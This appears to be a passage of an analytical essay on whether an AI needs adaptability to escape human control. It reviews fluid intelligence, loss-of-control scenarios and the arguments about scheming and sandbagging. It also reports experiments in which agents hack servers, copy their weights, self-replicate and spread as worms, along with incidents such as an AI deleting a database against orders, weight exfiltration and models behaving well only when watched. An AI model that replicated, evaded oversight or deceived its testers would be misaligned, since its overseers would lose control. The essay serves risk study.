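# Must an AI Be Able to Handle Unanticipated Obstacles to Escape Human Control?

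## What counts as an unanticipated obstacle, and what is loss of control?

In discussions of AI, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct a system. In many of the scenarios researchers describe, a system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help (autonomous replication), gathers money and computing power, and evades whoever tries to shut it down. It could meet many setbacks along the way. People disagree about whether it would need real adaptability to get past them, or whether well-practised skills, applied quickly and on a large scale, would be enough. Much of that disagreement is about what counts as a new setback.

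### Four kinds of obstacle

Suppose an AI agent (for now, a model that takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser) tries to rent a server. It fills in the hosting company's order form, but the payment processor rejects its card. The agent pays another way, and the company then asks for a passport scan and a live photograph of the customer's face. The agent gets past that check too. Two days later, an administrator at the company notices odd traffic from the new account and starts reading the logs.

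The rejected card is a variant of a known problem. A great many web pages and manuals describe failed payments, and the usual remedies (checking the address, trying another card or another company) work almost everywhere. The agent only has to recognise the situation and fill in the details.

The identity check may require more. An agent might know how to hire a freelancer online and how to complete a sign-up form, but never have seen a case where someone hired a freelancer to get through a sign-up. If it hires a person to sit in front of the camera, it has combined known solutions in a new way.

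Suppose instead that the company introduced a check last week that resembles no earlier one, and the page does not explain what the customer has to do. This is a new kind of problem, because no stored remedy fits, alone or combined with others. The agent has to try things, watch what happens and form a theory of how the check works.

The administrator is different because she responds to the agent. An adaptive opponent is a person or system that watches what the agent does and changes its defences in response, so a trick that worked once may not work again. Not every opponent is hard to handle. If an administrator suspends the account and sends a form letter, as thousands of others do, the agent faces only a variant of a familiar obstacle. But an opponent can keep producing obstacles, and can choose the ones the agent handles badly.

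An unanticipated obstacle is something that blocks an agent's plan and that neither its training nor its instructions prepared it for. For most agents, the unexplained check qualifies and the rejected card does not. New combinations of familiar elements are borderline cases. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, on this point. Chollet said people use "reasoning" to mean both retrieving a stored template and filling in new values, and building a new solution on the spot from pieces of old ones. He thought the second was far harder and largely beyond the language models of the time. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed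 at nine, although nine is no harder for anyone who understands the method.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, but they still do worse when familiar tasks are altered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran 89 programming tasks alongside versions in which another team had changed the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at the originals and 68.0% at the altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, and an agent that still succeeds about two times in three can often cope when the details change.

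### What an agent is made of

*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. On its own, the model takes in a text prompt, produces a text answer and stops. The agent acts in a loop, taking in the result of each action before it chooses the next.

The harness is the software that feeds the model information, carries out the actions it requests and keeps its notes. Usage varies, and some engineers reserve "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. A model that gives up at the rejected card in one harness might carry on in another that prompts it to retry and records what it has already tried.

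In agentic reinforcement learning, a model practises multi-step tasks using tools. Developers score each attempt, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that shape its behaviour) to make high-scoring actions more likely. Obstacles that appear often enough in these tasks are no longer unanticipated.

### New to whom?

Novelty is therefore always relative to a particular system. A model's training distribution is the range of situations it was trained on and how often each occurred, and an obstacle is new to the model to the extent that it falls outside that range. What seems unusual to a person is a poor guide to what is new to a model. Patel raised this with Chollet as a difficulty for Chollet's whole approach, arguing that models have seen so much that people struggle to tell whether a given example lies inside the distribution.

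Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already asked for a stricter standard. A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have written their knowledge of it into the software. He used "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Applying this standard to the server-renting agent means examining its harness as well as its training data. If an engineer has added a page of advice on identity checks to the harness, the agent's success at those checks is partly due to the engineer.

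Outsiders can rarely establish any of this. The ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and their designers took unusual care to keep them unfamiliar, making each puzzle distinct and keeping the official test set private. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained grids of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model, but it could not tell whether the developers had trained for the test on purpose. The type of puzzle was therefore not new to Gemini 3, though the individual test puzzles may well have been.

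It is easier to prove that a model saw a problem in training than to rule it out. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers let Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base keep writing after it had answered a test question. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, along with their reference solutions, which shows that it had seen them. The absence of such copying is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen the problems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that works consistently across types of contamination and stages of training. Exposure to real-world obstacles is even harder to rule out, because there is no list of them to check against the training data.

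When an agent gets past an unusual identity check, an observer usually cannot tell whether it improvised or recalled a known solution. This makes little difference to the company whose server the agent now occupies, but it is important for predicting what the agent will do at the next check.

### Fluid intelligence and practised skill

The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction in people between fluid intelligence, the ability to work out how to act in an unfamiliar situation, and crystallized intelligence, the competence that comes from experience. A chess player with a minute on the clock relies almost entirely on patterns they already know, but with two hours they can work things out. "Practised skill" is a plainer name for crystallized intelligence and suits machines better.

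In some AI systems, engineers can separate practised skill from fluid intelligence. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, has a neural network that proposes promising moves and a search procedure that looks ahead from them. The network's quick judgement is practised skill, and whatever the search adds is, roughly, fluid intelligence. During training, the program plays against itself, and the network learns from the better moves that the search finds. The network can then quickly propose moves that once required a search.

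A large stock of skills can thus partly make up for a weak ability to work things out, and vice versa. Something similar is true of language models, which can answer at once or reason at length first. Developers train them on successful reasoning, which turns what once took long deliberation into habit.

Memory and reasoning can replace each other only up to a point. A brilliant reasoner who knew only what people knew in the year 600 could not rent a server, however long it thought. Chollet conceded to Patel that reasoning needs memory, because it needs building blocks. But he held that memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the world doesn't change, and that intelligence becomes necessary once there is change and uncertainty. If he is right, how much intelligence a runaway AI would need depends largely on how much change and uncertainty it would meet.

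Chollet's 2019 paper turned the distinction into a definition. Intelligence, on his account, is efficiency in acquiring skills, judged against what the learner already had and what it went through to learn. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and he averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each one by how much skill at it is worth.

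Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Generalization difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the test departs from the practice. Chollet defines it using the shortest program that would solve the task well enough. The difficulty is the fraction of that program someone would still have to write, given the system as it started and the shortest program that does best on the practice cases. If the practice solution already works on the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs. Priors are the share of the solution present in the system before it begins. Experience is the relevant, new information the system takes in while learning, so repetition that a quick learner wouldn't need does not count against it. Because priors and experience are in the denominator, a system that needed less of either scores higher for the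 same result. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered the definition as a useful guide for research and did not claim it was the only valid one.

Chollet divided by priors and experience because developers can otherwise achieve high skill just by using unlimited training data. If one agent learns to rent servers in ten tries and another needs to practise on a million sign-up pages to do it equally well, his measure ranks the first far above the second, even though both would cause a hosting company the same trouble.

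A low score on such a measure, or on the ARC puzzles that Chollet built in the same spirit, is evidence about how a system would cope with a new kind of problem, but not about how many of the obstacles in its path would be of a new kind. Chollet's grades of generalization help to distinguish the two. Local generalization, or robustness, covers new cases of a familiar task, such as the rejected card. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers unforeseen situations within a family of related tasks, such as driving anywhere or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In 2019 he doubted that any AI system had got that far. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. Renting servers, moving money and installing software look like a family of related tasks, so an AI escaping control might need flexibility without needing anything like the full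 human range.

### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the term when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

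To sort this out, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four such definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Three degrees came out of this:

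- Deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. In one case a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a scenario called "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
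- Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as with human extinction.

Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell into the lower category of deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control proper. They cap deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

The scheme has a weakness here because Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, reasoning that longer-lasting harm does more damage. That seems fair for blackouts and pandemics, but it works poorly for an agent that quietly kept a few hundred copies of itself running on rented servers for a year and did little with them. The agent would be very hard to stop but do very little damage, so its persistence rating would be about the same as the wiped database's. Stix and colleagues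 do allow that loss of control can happen gradually, and that it may be difficult to pinpoint when it happens, especially in advance.

The degrees also differ in what they require of the AI. The coding AI that wiped the database did not have to overcome anyone, while the system in "CyberChain Reaction" holds on despite people working against it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report links loss of control to abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. An AI that evades oversight faces adaptive opponents almost by definition, and the longer its plan runs, the more likely it is to meet an obstacle nobody foresaw.

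## Why might an AI that cannot handle novelty be unable to escape human control?

An AI that evades oversight has people working against it, and they can confront it with things it has never met. If it copes badly with anything new, it should sooner or later lose. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. To escape human control and stay out of it, an AI has to beat people who respond to what it does.
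2. Their responses put the AI in situations outside its training distribution.
3. An AI with weak fluid intelligence fails in such situations.
4. So an AI with weak fluid intelligence cannot escape for long.

These lines come from different people, and some who accept the earlier ones reject the last.

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to making the whole argument. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of model inside most current agents.) The post's author thinks training makes these models very skilled wherever data is plentiful but leaves their fluid intelligence far below a human's, and compares them to "a horde of precocious 12-year olds, each with a different hyperfixation". The author considers this great news, while it lasts, for alignment risk, the danger that an AI will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

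Scheming, where an AI hides an aim such as escaping human control from the people overseeing it, might take very good general reasoning to do successfully. Developers can test the AI regularly, examine its internal workings for signs of deception, set specialised AIs to watch it, and secure the computers it runs on. An AI that cannot work out a deception subtle enough for all of these defences will probably be caught by one of them. For example, an AI might plan to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Language models do their longer reasoning by writing it out, so such a plan should leave traces somewhere, unless the model can do all the planning in a single pass through its network. The author hedges most of this, and puts only about 20% on worlds where weak fluid intelligence seriously slows AI progress compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The post gives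 no probability for the safety claim itself.

Chollet is the best-known advocate of the idea that models fail in new situations. In his 2024 interview with Patel, he argued that the world changes too much for anyone to memorise it. Many insects, he said, get by on fixed programs that evolved in their nervous systems, but this works only as long as their surroundings stay predictable. He concluded that bigger language models would not become generally intelligent. That is a claim about capability, and it does not show that they would be safe.

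Chollet has written about a different danger. In 2018 he warned that Facebook, with psychological profiles of over two billion people, could use AI to become a "totalitarian panopticon", according to VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet*. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* summarises his essay from the same year, which describes an algorithm that can both observe a person's mental state and act on it in a continuous loop, and so hijack what they believe and do. A system that chooses the next post in a news feed relies mostly on practised skill, applied to a great many people, so weak fluid intelligence in the system would do little to protect them.

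Two other sources accept parts of the argument but reject its conclusion. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that an agent in a contest faces novelty because its opponents "seek out and play strategies that it has the least experience with". *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), by an OpenAI researcher who was an early developer of the Lean proof checker, grants most of what critics say about fluid intelligence. It accepts that models need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, that they learn only superficially once deployed, and that their high test scores may partly reflect how hard it is for testers to simulate new and hostile situations. But the researcher no longer thinks these limits reduce the risk much, because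 the models' power to steer events is growing quickly despite them.

### How many responses does an escape need?

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, made the idea behind the first line precise. He called anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances a regulator. His law of requisite variety says that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are distinct disturbances to counter. A runaway agent is a regulator in this sense because it has to keep at least one copy of itself running despite whatever the defenders do.

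Suppose the defenders have three moves and the agent has three responses:

| Defenders' move | Agent switches to another hosting company | Agent pays from a reserve account | Agent rewrites its own software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting company closes the account | runs | stops | stops |
| Payment provider freezes the agent's money | stops | runs | stops |
| Security firm circulates a pattern that identifies the agent's code | stops | stops | runs |

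Each column contains "runs" only once, so each response works against only one move, and an agent needs all three responses to survive all three moves. More generally, if each response counters at most $k$ of the $D$ possible moves, the agent needs at least $D/k$ responses. The simple form of Ashby's law is the case where $k = 1$.

Suppose the agent cannot rewrite its software. If the defenders picked a move at random each week, the agent would have a 2/3 chance of surviving each week and a $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%, chance of surviving five weeks in a row. But a defender who had noticed the gap would circulate the code pattern in the first week. An adaptive opponent is much more dangerous than bad luck because it can choose the move that the agent cannot counter.

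Ashby's count includes responses regardless of where they come from. An agent could have learned all three columns in training, so enough practised skills satisfy the law as well as improvisation does. The agent only has to improvise when the defenders add a row, for instance by requiring every customer to pass a new kind of identity check. Every cell in that row is "stops" until the agent comes up with a new column. The law therefore supports the claim that escaping takes a wide repertoire, but it supports the safety argument only if defenders keep adding rows that the agent's training did not cover. Broad responses also help the agent. For example, copies at fifty hosting companies will survive the closure of any one account, whatever the reason.

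*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of requisite variety to people who are trying to stay in control. In its account, a controller can lack variety by having too few kinds of response, by reacting too slowly, or by being unable to reach the place where the trouble is. An administrator who reads her logs two days after an intrusion lacks variety in this sense, even if she knows a dozen good countermeasures. An agent with only three stored routines could evade her for quite a while if each routine takes a few seconds.

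### Do defenders produce new situations?

Small changes can make a system fail if it can only do what it has practised. Chollet gave Patel the example of a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area, which he expected to fail in New York, let alone in London, where people drive on the left. An opponent can make such changes on purpose and, as Barnett and Gillen remark, gains by attacking where the other side has had the least practice.

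But defenders can only exploit an AI's inability to handle novelty if they notice the agent, work out what it does badly and build something that targets that weakness. Most companies use standard security products and procedures, which are well documented. A defence that many companies use is likely to appear in a model's training data, and developers can also train agents on it directly.

People don't handle novelty reliably either. The LessWrong post suggests testing models on "trap" games, such as a version of chess in which controlling the centre of the board is a bad idea. It adds that a fair comparison is hard to find, because humans also often do badly at traps and need time to learn a new situation. A security team that has never dealt with a runaway AI would have the same problem, since it too would be outside its range of experience, at least at first.

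It seems that opponents can create situations an agent has never met, and that determined ones will. But the argument works only if they nearly always do so, because an agent that mostly meets routine defences can mostly get by with routine responses.

### Cannot, or rarely?

The claim that models fail at anything new was easier to defend in 2024, when Chollet thought an ordinary day contained more novelty than any language model could handle. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* lists some evidence against it. Models play the negotiation game Diplomacy well without special training. They have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training data has probably not changed much. They used to answer a reversed riddle as if it were the familiar one, but now they distinguish the two. They also do better when they are free to reason for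 longer, which suggests they are not only looking answers up.

*Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* defines fluid intelligence as whatever longer thought adds to a quick answer. Current models clearly have some by this definition, and how much they show depends partly on how much computing time they get.

Models still make plenty of mistakes, and according to the post, they are poor at recognising when they are wrong or unsure. In *Claude Plays Pokémon*, where Anthropic's model plays a video game over many hours, the model wrote itself bad notes and got stuck. This kind of weakness would seriously hinder an escaped AI. An agent that misreads why its hosting account closed, and records the wrong reason, will rely on that reason at the next hosting company.

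The realistic version of the claim is that such systems often fail, but not always. If an agent gets past each new obstacle with probability $p$, and one failure ends the run, it gets past $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets past each obstacle 70% of the time would clear ten in a row about 3% of the time. With odds of 20% and five obstacles, it would succeed about three times in 10,000. The odds are invented, but they show how an agent that is fairly good at each step can be very unlikely to get through a long series of them, which is the best point in favor of the safety argument. But the chance is not zero, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

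The conclusion also rules out only a long escape. The AI could still be free for an afternoon before it gets stuck.

### Losing control without a contest

Suppose a group of hospitals lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. At first a manager approves every order. After some months she reads a weekly summary instead of the stock counts, and after a year she has stopped questioning the summary because it is nearly always right. The staff who knew the suppliers retire, and nobody replaces them. When the agent starts buying things the hospitals do not want, the manager can switch it off, but the wards would run out of supplies within days. She cannot easily correct it either, because she no longer knows what a sensible order looks like. All of this can happen without the agent facing an unfamiliar obstacle or an opponent.

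Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Exercising control requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. In the hospital example, the manager loses all three abilities, in that order. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause this loss.

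They draw on earlier work about larger versions of the same process. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described how the economy, culture and states could each gradually drift away from human preferences because of the incentives within them. Bales (2024) distinguished three ways people might lose power to AI. In domination, the only one that closely resembles a fight, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

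A defender of the safety argument could reply, with some justification, that this changes the subject. Chin and colleagues use "control" much more broadly than most people who write about runaway AI. On their definition, a food shortage caused by AI would count as a loss of control even if someone could easily shut the AI down. If losing control instead means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct a system, the hospital case qualifies only because stopping the agent has become too disruptive.

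Dependence on an AI still seems enough to count as a loss of human control. It can be very hard to undo, and the AI's skill at familiar tasks makes it worse, because people hand over more decisions to a system that is usually right. Even if every premise of the safety argument holds, the argument covers only escape, not loss of control through dependence.

### How long would the protection last?

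The LessWrong post includes the words "while it lasts" because its author expects that someone will eventually find methods that learn from much less data. The author guesses that AI-assisted research will lead to systems with superhuman fluid intelligence, probably fairly soon. The change could be abrupt, because companies would by then have huge stocks of chips and data that a better method could use at once (an "overhang"). Safety techniques developed on language models might stop working, and the good behaviour of those models would offer little reassurance about successors that were built differently. The author also thinks theft would be a bigger problem, because more of the value would lie in a secret idea and less in the model's weights.

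One commenter under the post argues that weak fluid intelligence would delay a major change in AI but make it more dangerous when it came. Researchers at Google DeepMind have endorsed a safety approach which assumes that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities". If language models turn out to be inefficient learners, progress will slow for a time, companies will have a strong incentive to try other designs, and the one that works may produce such a jump.

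Chollet is among the people already working on it. On his website, he lists algorithms capable of "autonomous abstraction", which he equates with general intelligence, as one of his main interests, and he has co-founded a company called Ndea. Lightcone's podcast interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (artificial general intelligence), from 2026, presents him as trying to build intelligence from first principles instead of scaling up what already works.

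The protection could also gradually weaken without a new idea. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* describes AI research as largely a well-defined game in which researchers try to improve a few carefully chosen measures. Models can help by trying a very wide range of approaches at small scale, going through huge amounts of data and solving hard mathematical problems, all of which could come from practised skill. The OpenAI researcher admits that other bottlenecks remain, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale up and waiting for large runs to finish. The LessWrong author describes a similar case, in which AIs are excellent assistants but never replace senior researchers, and imagines a tenfold speed-up over years of work. The two disagree mostly about how fast this will happen.

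Another commenter notes that weak fluid intelligence hurts much more if a system can never remember its solution to a new problem. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a problem will usually fail each time the problem comes up if it forgets its solutions, but it needs to succeed only once if it keeps good notes and shares them with its copies.

Regular testing, the LessWrong post's first layer of defence, may not reveal when an AI is no longer limited by an inability to handle novelty. The OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that they will behave well whenever they believe someone is watching, so good test results will be less and less informative. The LessWrong post lists recognising that "this situation seems contrived" as one sign of fluid intelligence, and adds that models already do some of this. An AI that gains fluid intelligence may therefore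 also be better at hiding it from testers.

### Do usefulness and danger arrive together?

Barnett and Gillen offer a different reason to doubt that the protection is worth much. They think that to do the most valuable work, an AI would have to be good at overcoming new obstacles, and that this ability would make it goal-directed and very likely dangerous.

The argument starts from tasks on the scale of curing cancer. People can say what success would look like but cannot list the steps, and the obstacles are varied and hard to foresee. A system could in principle store a strategy for each obstacle, but there are so many that working out every strategy beforehand would take a huge amount of computation. Working out a response when an obstacle appears takes much less. To do that, the system needs some way of telling which responses lead towards the desired outcome, so it must in some form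 store the outcome and search for ways to reach it.

Barnett and Gillen put this kind of goal into a formula. Let $a_{0..t}$ be the system's early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ the later state of the world, and $g$ the goal. A goal is about outcomes if

$$I(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Once you know the outcome, knowing what the system did adds almost no information about whether it reached its goal. "A copy is running on Friday" is a goal like that. "Never lie on a form" is a constraint, and you can tell whether the system obeyed it from its actions, whatever happened later.

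Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training, so Barnett and Gillen expect the system to end up with a goal its developers did not intend. They expect it to treat escape as another problem to solve in pursuing that goal, no harder than the ones it solves routinely. It might ask a sympathetic researcher to persuade a government to steal it, or exploit a flaw in its virtual machine to falsify the logs. If they are right, weak adaptability keeps an AI safe only as long as it also keeps the AI from doing the most important work.

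They concede that some useful tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, do not require the ability to handle novel obstacles, and that an AI can do them well and still be safe. They also accept that a goal-directed system may have constraints, though they expect simple ones to fail. For example, an AI that must never say anything false can still mislead people by choosing what to reveal. They thought GPT-4, the leading model when they wrote, often stopped behaving like a goal-directed system when it met new obstacles.

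Some argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another in "roughly the same reference class". The best reply is that this depends on which obstacles belong in the class. An AI might become very good at overcoming obstacles in mathematics, where it can check an idea at once and the problem does not change in response, without becoming good at getting round an administrator who hides what she is doing. Such an AI would be useful long before it was dangerous, and might never become dangerous.

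Recent progress gives this reply some support. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* reports that models are already leading to breakthroughs in mathematics, although its author thinks they learn far less efficiently than people. If those breakthroughs did not require much ability to handle novelty, then some of the most valuable research is possible without the trait that worries Barnett and Gillen. If they did require it, then the claim that today's models cannot handle novelty is out of date, at least in mathematics.

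The reply is much weaker for software. Barnett and Gillen note that hard research takes skills that are just as useful for planning an escape, such as working out how a complex system behaves from limited, indirect evidence. In computer security the two reference classes are almost the same, since an agent could escape through the same flaw it finds for a client. Developers train their models especially hard on programming, and the LessWrong author thinks the models are already superhuman in some related areas, including cybersecurity.

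## Which steps of autonomous replication call for improvisation?

To survive on its own, an agent that breaks into someone else's server also needs a copy of its model, money to buy what it cannot steal, software that works on the new machine, and a way to stay there after somebody notices it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, worked through this sequence in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It imagined agents running outside human control on published or stolen weights, and found no decisive barrier to their numbers growing. Its main example of income was business email compromise, a scam in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay money into the wrong account. Agents that took 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought the authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread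 across many small, hidden clusters of computers.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent for one A100, an older data-centre chip, at $1–2 an hour. At that price, an income of $100 million would rent roughly 5,700 to 11,400 chips for a full year, and each could run a model that copied itself in their tests.

METR described how rogue populations might develop but did not forecast that they would. The income estimate assumes that agents can compete with experienced fraudsters. The scenario also assumes that someone will rent them chips, though they would be bidding against every legitimate customer. Several ordinary barriers can together stop an agent even if no single one would. The leading developers also seem less inclined than before to tie their rules to autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's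 safety policy once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that the 2026 version dropped it as a trigger. OpenAI no longer holds back releases over it.

The server-renting example had four kinds of obstacle: variants of known problems, new combinations of known solutions, new kinds of problem, and adaptive opponents. Sorted that way, the steps look like this:

| Step | What is routine | What usually gets in the way | Kind of obstacle |
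| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting a copy of the model | Downloading published weights | For a closed model, the developer's security team | Adaptive opponent, or none if the weights are public |
| Getting money | Online work and fraud that many people already do | Frozen payments, then a bank's investigators | Variant of a known problem, then adaptive opponent |
| Getting computers | Renting servers, or breaking into badly maintained ones | Identity checks, or software the agent has not met | New combination, or variant of a known problem |
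| Installing and running the copy | Following published instructions | Missing software, odd hardware, full disks | Mostly variants of known problems |
| Staying in place | Restarting after a crash, keeping spare copies | An administrator who investigates and changes the defences | Adaptive opponent |

No step of autonomous replication inherently requires the agent to solve a new kind of problem, but a defender or an unusual piece of equipment can create one at any step. This is most likely at the end, when someone is trying to remove the agent.

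### Getting the model and the money

If a developer has published a model's weights, the first step is to download them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that Air and colleagues tested, takes up about 119 gigabytes. Some of their agents worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it.

Closed models such as Claude and GPT are harder to copy because a security team defends the computers that store their weights. Much of the evidence on such copying is about whether models would try it. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that they would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. But the researchers had made the copying easy, so the result is little evidence of whether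 the model could have beaten a security team.

A model might instead train its own successor. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried several ways for a model to reproduce and found that small language models can replicate, improve under selection and adapt to narrow niches. For a large model, teaching an offspring is not yet technically or economically feasible. A large runaway model would therefore have to copy its own weights or settle for installing some other model.

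An agent that steals its computing power can skip the money step. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. It does its reasoning on the computers it has taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Such an agent avoids frozen payments and bank investigators, but the owners of the computers become an obstacle.

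### Renting computers or breaking into them

In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, and ran five leading models on it. They divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but might soon do so with improvements in those areas or with human help. An agent that hired someone to appear on camera for an identity check would be getting such help.

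Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 at the hardest difficulty. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts would pass about half the time. This makes sense for a cautious safety test, because a real agent could also try ten times if its failures went unnoticed.

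These scores are out of date. Air and colleagues report that the institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although its testers saw no model try to replicate of its own accord. Most of the more recent experiments avoid the identity check by having the agent break into a computer.

Air and colleagues, who work at the research group Palisade, gave agents one instruction: get into a web server, find its login details, and install a working copy of a model there, along with the harness. Each server had a single, fairly easy security flaw, and the agents had to find out what it was. Counting only the runs in which the model did not refuse, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B finished the job in 9 of 47 attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller and newer model, finished in 16 of 48. Anthropic's models improved quickly from one generation to the next:

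| Model | Runs | Took over the server | Copied the weights | Working copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Even the oldest of the three models broke in every time. Almost all the progress was in the routine steps that followed, moving a very large set of files and getting a model server to start. Stronger models have come out since February, so 81% is probably out of date for a task this easy.

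The copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one instruction that contained no attack code. It broke into a server in the United States, and its copies then broke into servers in Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. A single chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. In more controlled runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

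The design made the task a good deal easier. The instruction named the server to attack, nothing on the server tried to detect or slow an intruder, the first flaw led to the login details, and each target had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that in the real world, the main bottleneck is probably finding servers with suitable chips that are both reachable and easy to break into. That is largely a matter of searching, and an agent can do a lot of searching without being inventive.

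The worm that Guan and colleagues built faced a wider variety of machines. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small household-type devices, all with common security weaknesses. In an average run, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Small devices cannot run the model, so copies there sent their requests to infected machines that could.

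Three of the flaws the worm exploited became public in 2026, after its model's training ended. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent overcoming an obstacle that its training could not have covered, but the worm had read the security notices. Turning a written description of a flaw into a working attack takes more than recall but is easier than finding the flaw from scratch. It's close to what the table calls a new combination.

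Guan and colleagues distinguish the information a model has from its ability to reason and decide. They argue that earlier tests made small models look weaker than they are because the models knew less. Their harness supplied missing facts when they became relevant, kept notes, and split the work into stages. Without it, models of this size repeated attacks that had already failed and lost track of which machine they were connected to. If Guan and colleagues are right, a well-designed harness can make up for some of what looks like missing intelligence.

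### Getting the copy to run

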